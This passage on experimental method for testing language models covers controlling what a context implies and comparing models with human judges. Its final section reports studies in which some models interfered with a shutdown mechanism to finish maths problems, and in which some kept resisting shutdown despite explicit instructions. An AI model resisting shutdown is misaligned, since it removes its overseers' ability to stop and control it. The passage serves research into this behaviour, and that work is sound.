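A more direct test is to identify what the context might reveal, state it in every version, and see whether the effect disappears. If a patient's tone might indicate how bad the pain is, both versions can give the pain as 6 out of 10. If a friend seems more likely to cooperate than a business rival, the other player can already have chosen to defect in both stories. If the model still treats the two versions differently, it is not using the context to guess that fact.

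The model may still be using the context as evidence of something else, such as how much the other player's welfare matters. The experimenter then has to state that too, for instance by adding "only your own points count" to the prompt. No prompt can state every fact a model might infer from the context, but once it states the plausible ones, it is harder to argue that the model is using the context as evidence. If an added fact makes every model give the same answer, the context effect will disappear whether or not the models were using the context as evidence, so added facts should leave the choice open wherever possible.

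The alternative is to compare the model with informed people. Some should see only one version each, which shows how people react to it. Others should see both versions together, learn what is known about the situation, and judge whether the difference justifies different answers. If the second group considers the difference in wording irrelevant but the first group reacted to it, a model that also reacted may share the first group's bias. Agreement between a model and people who saw one version is therefore weaker evidence about whether different answers are justified than a considered judgement from people who saw both.

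The student survey by Chandramouli and Gernand shows why the human test needs as much care as the test of models. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. But the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics, so the order or topics, rather than the wording, may explain the difference.

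### Shutdown tests with unclear instructions

Stating the missing fact can also change how researchers interpret a safety test. Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, had reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) investigated whether this reflected a drive to survive or unclear instructions. The models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but the prompt did not make clear which took priority.

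The clarified instruction stated that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance rose from 84% to 100%, in 1,000 runs per instruction. Any action other than immediate compliance counted as a failure. With the clarified instruction, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown.

Missing information would produce this pattern, but so would a weak preference for staying on that a clear order could override. Google DeepMind accepts that its results leave room for such a preference. A clear instruction also may not always work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some models kept interfering with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to.
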